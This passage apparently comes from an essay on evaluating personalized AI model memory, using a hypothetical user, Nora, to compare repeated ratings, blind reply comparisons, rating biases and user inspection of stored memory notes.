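which equals 0.68 when a is 0.8. Even an assistant with perfect knowledge of the person would then match a single judgment only 80% of the time. The majority of three judgments would be right about 90% of the time, so repetition gives a better answer key as well as a realistic upper limit for the score. It also takes up people's time, and their preferences may really change between judgments.

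To detect real changes, the evaluator should collect new ratings without showing people their old ones, because people may tend to endorse their own words. When Kirk and colleagues showed people their own written preferences from two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still applied, but 47% also edited the text. HorizonBench's before-and-after ratings showed large shifts after a minority of life events.

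Another option is to have Nora choose blind between several replies to a new request, one using the assistant's memory of her after session 1, one using its memory of her after session 10, and one using its memory of Omar. If she increasingly chose the reply based on the more recent memory of her, that would be good evidence that the assistant was learning about her personally. *PRISM-X* makes a similar blind comparison between individual and general training, but it doesn't follow an assistant's memory as it grows.

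Blind choices are also biased. In *PRISM-X*, a first reply that was 100 characters longer had 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, and people gave higher ratings to more flattering models. An evaluator could match the replies for length, but that would hide any improvement that came from learning how long Nora wants answers to be.

People's behavior isn't obviously a better guide than their explicit choices. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the model that participants spoke to first, or wrote to most, was the one they explicitly preferred only about 30–39% of the time.

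The simplest way to check for lasting misreadings may be to show people what the assistant has stored about them. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were able to edit their memory profiles before submitting them. An evaluator could count such edits as errors in the user model. Nora would probably notice a mistaken note saying that she wants supplier e-mails sent without review, even if she had never complained about the e-mails. The evaluator would have to keep her edits from the assistant until the study was over, because the assistant could otherwise use them to correct the belief being measured.

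Inspecting the notes can't reveal wrong conclusions that the assistant draws from accurate notes. After Nora's promotion, the note "asked for short answers at work" still accurately records what she said, even if she now wants longer answers. To find that kind of error, the evaluator has to show her what the assistant would do next and ask whether she wants it.
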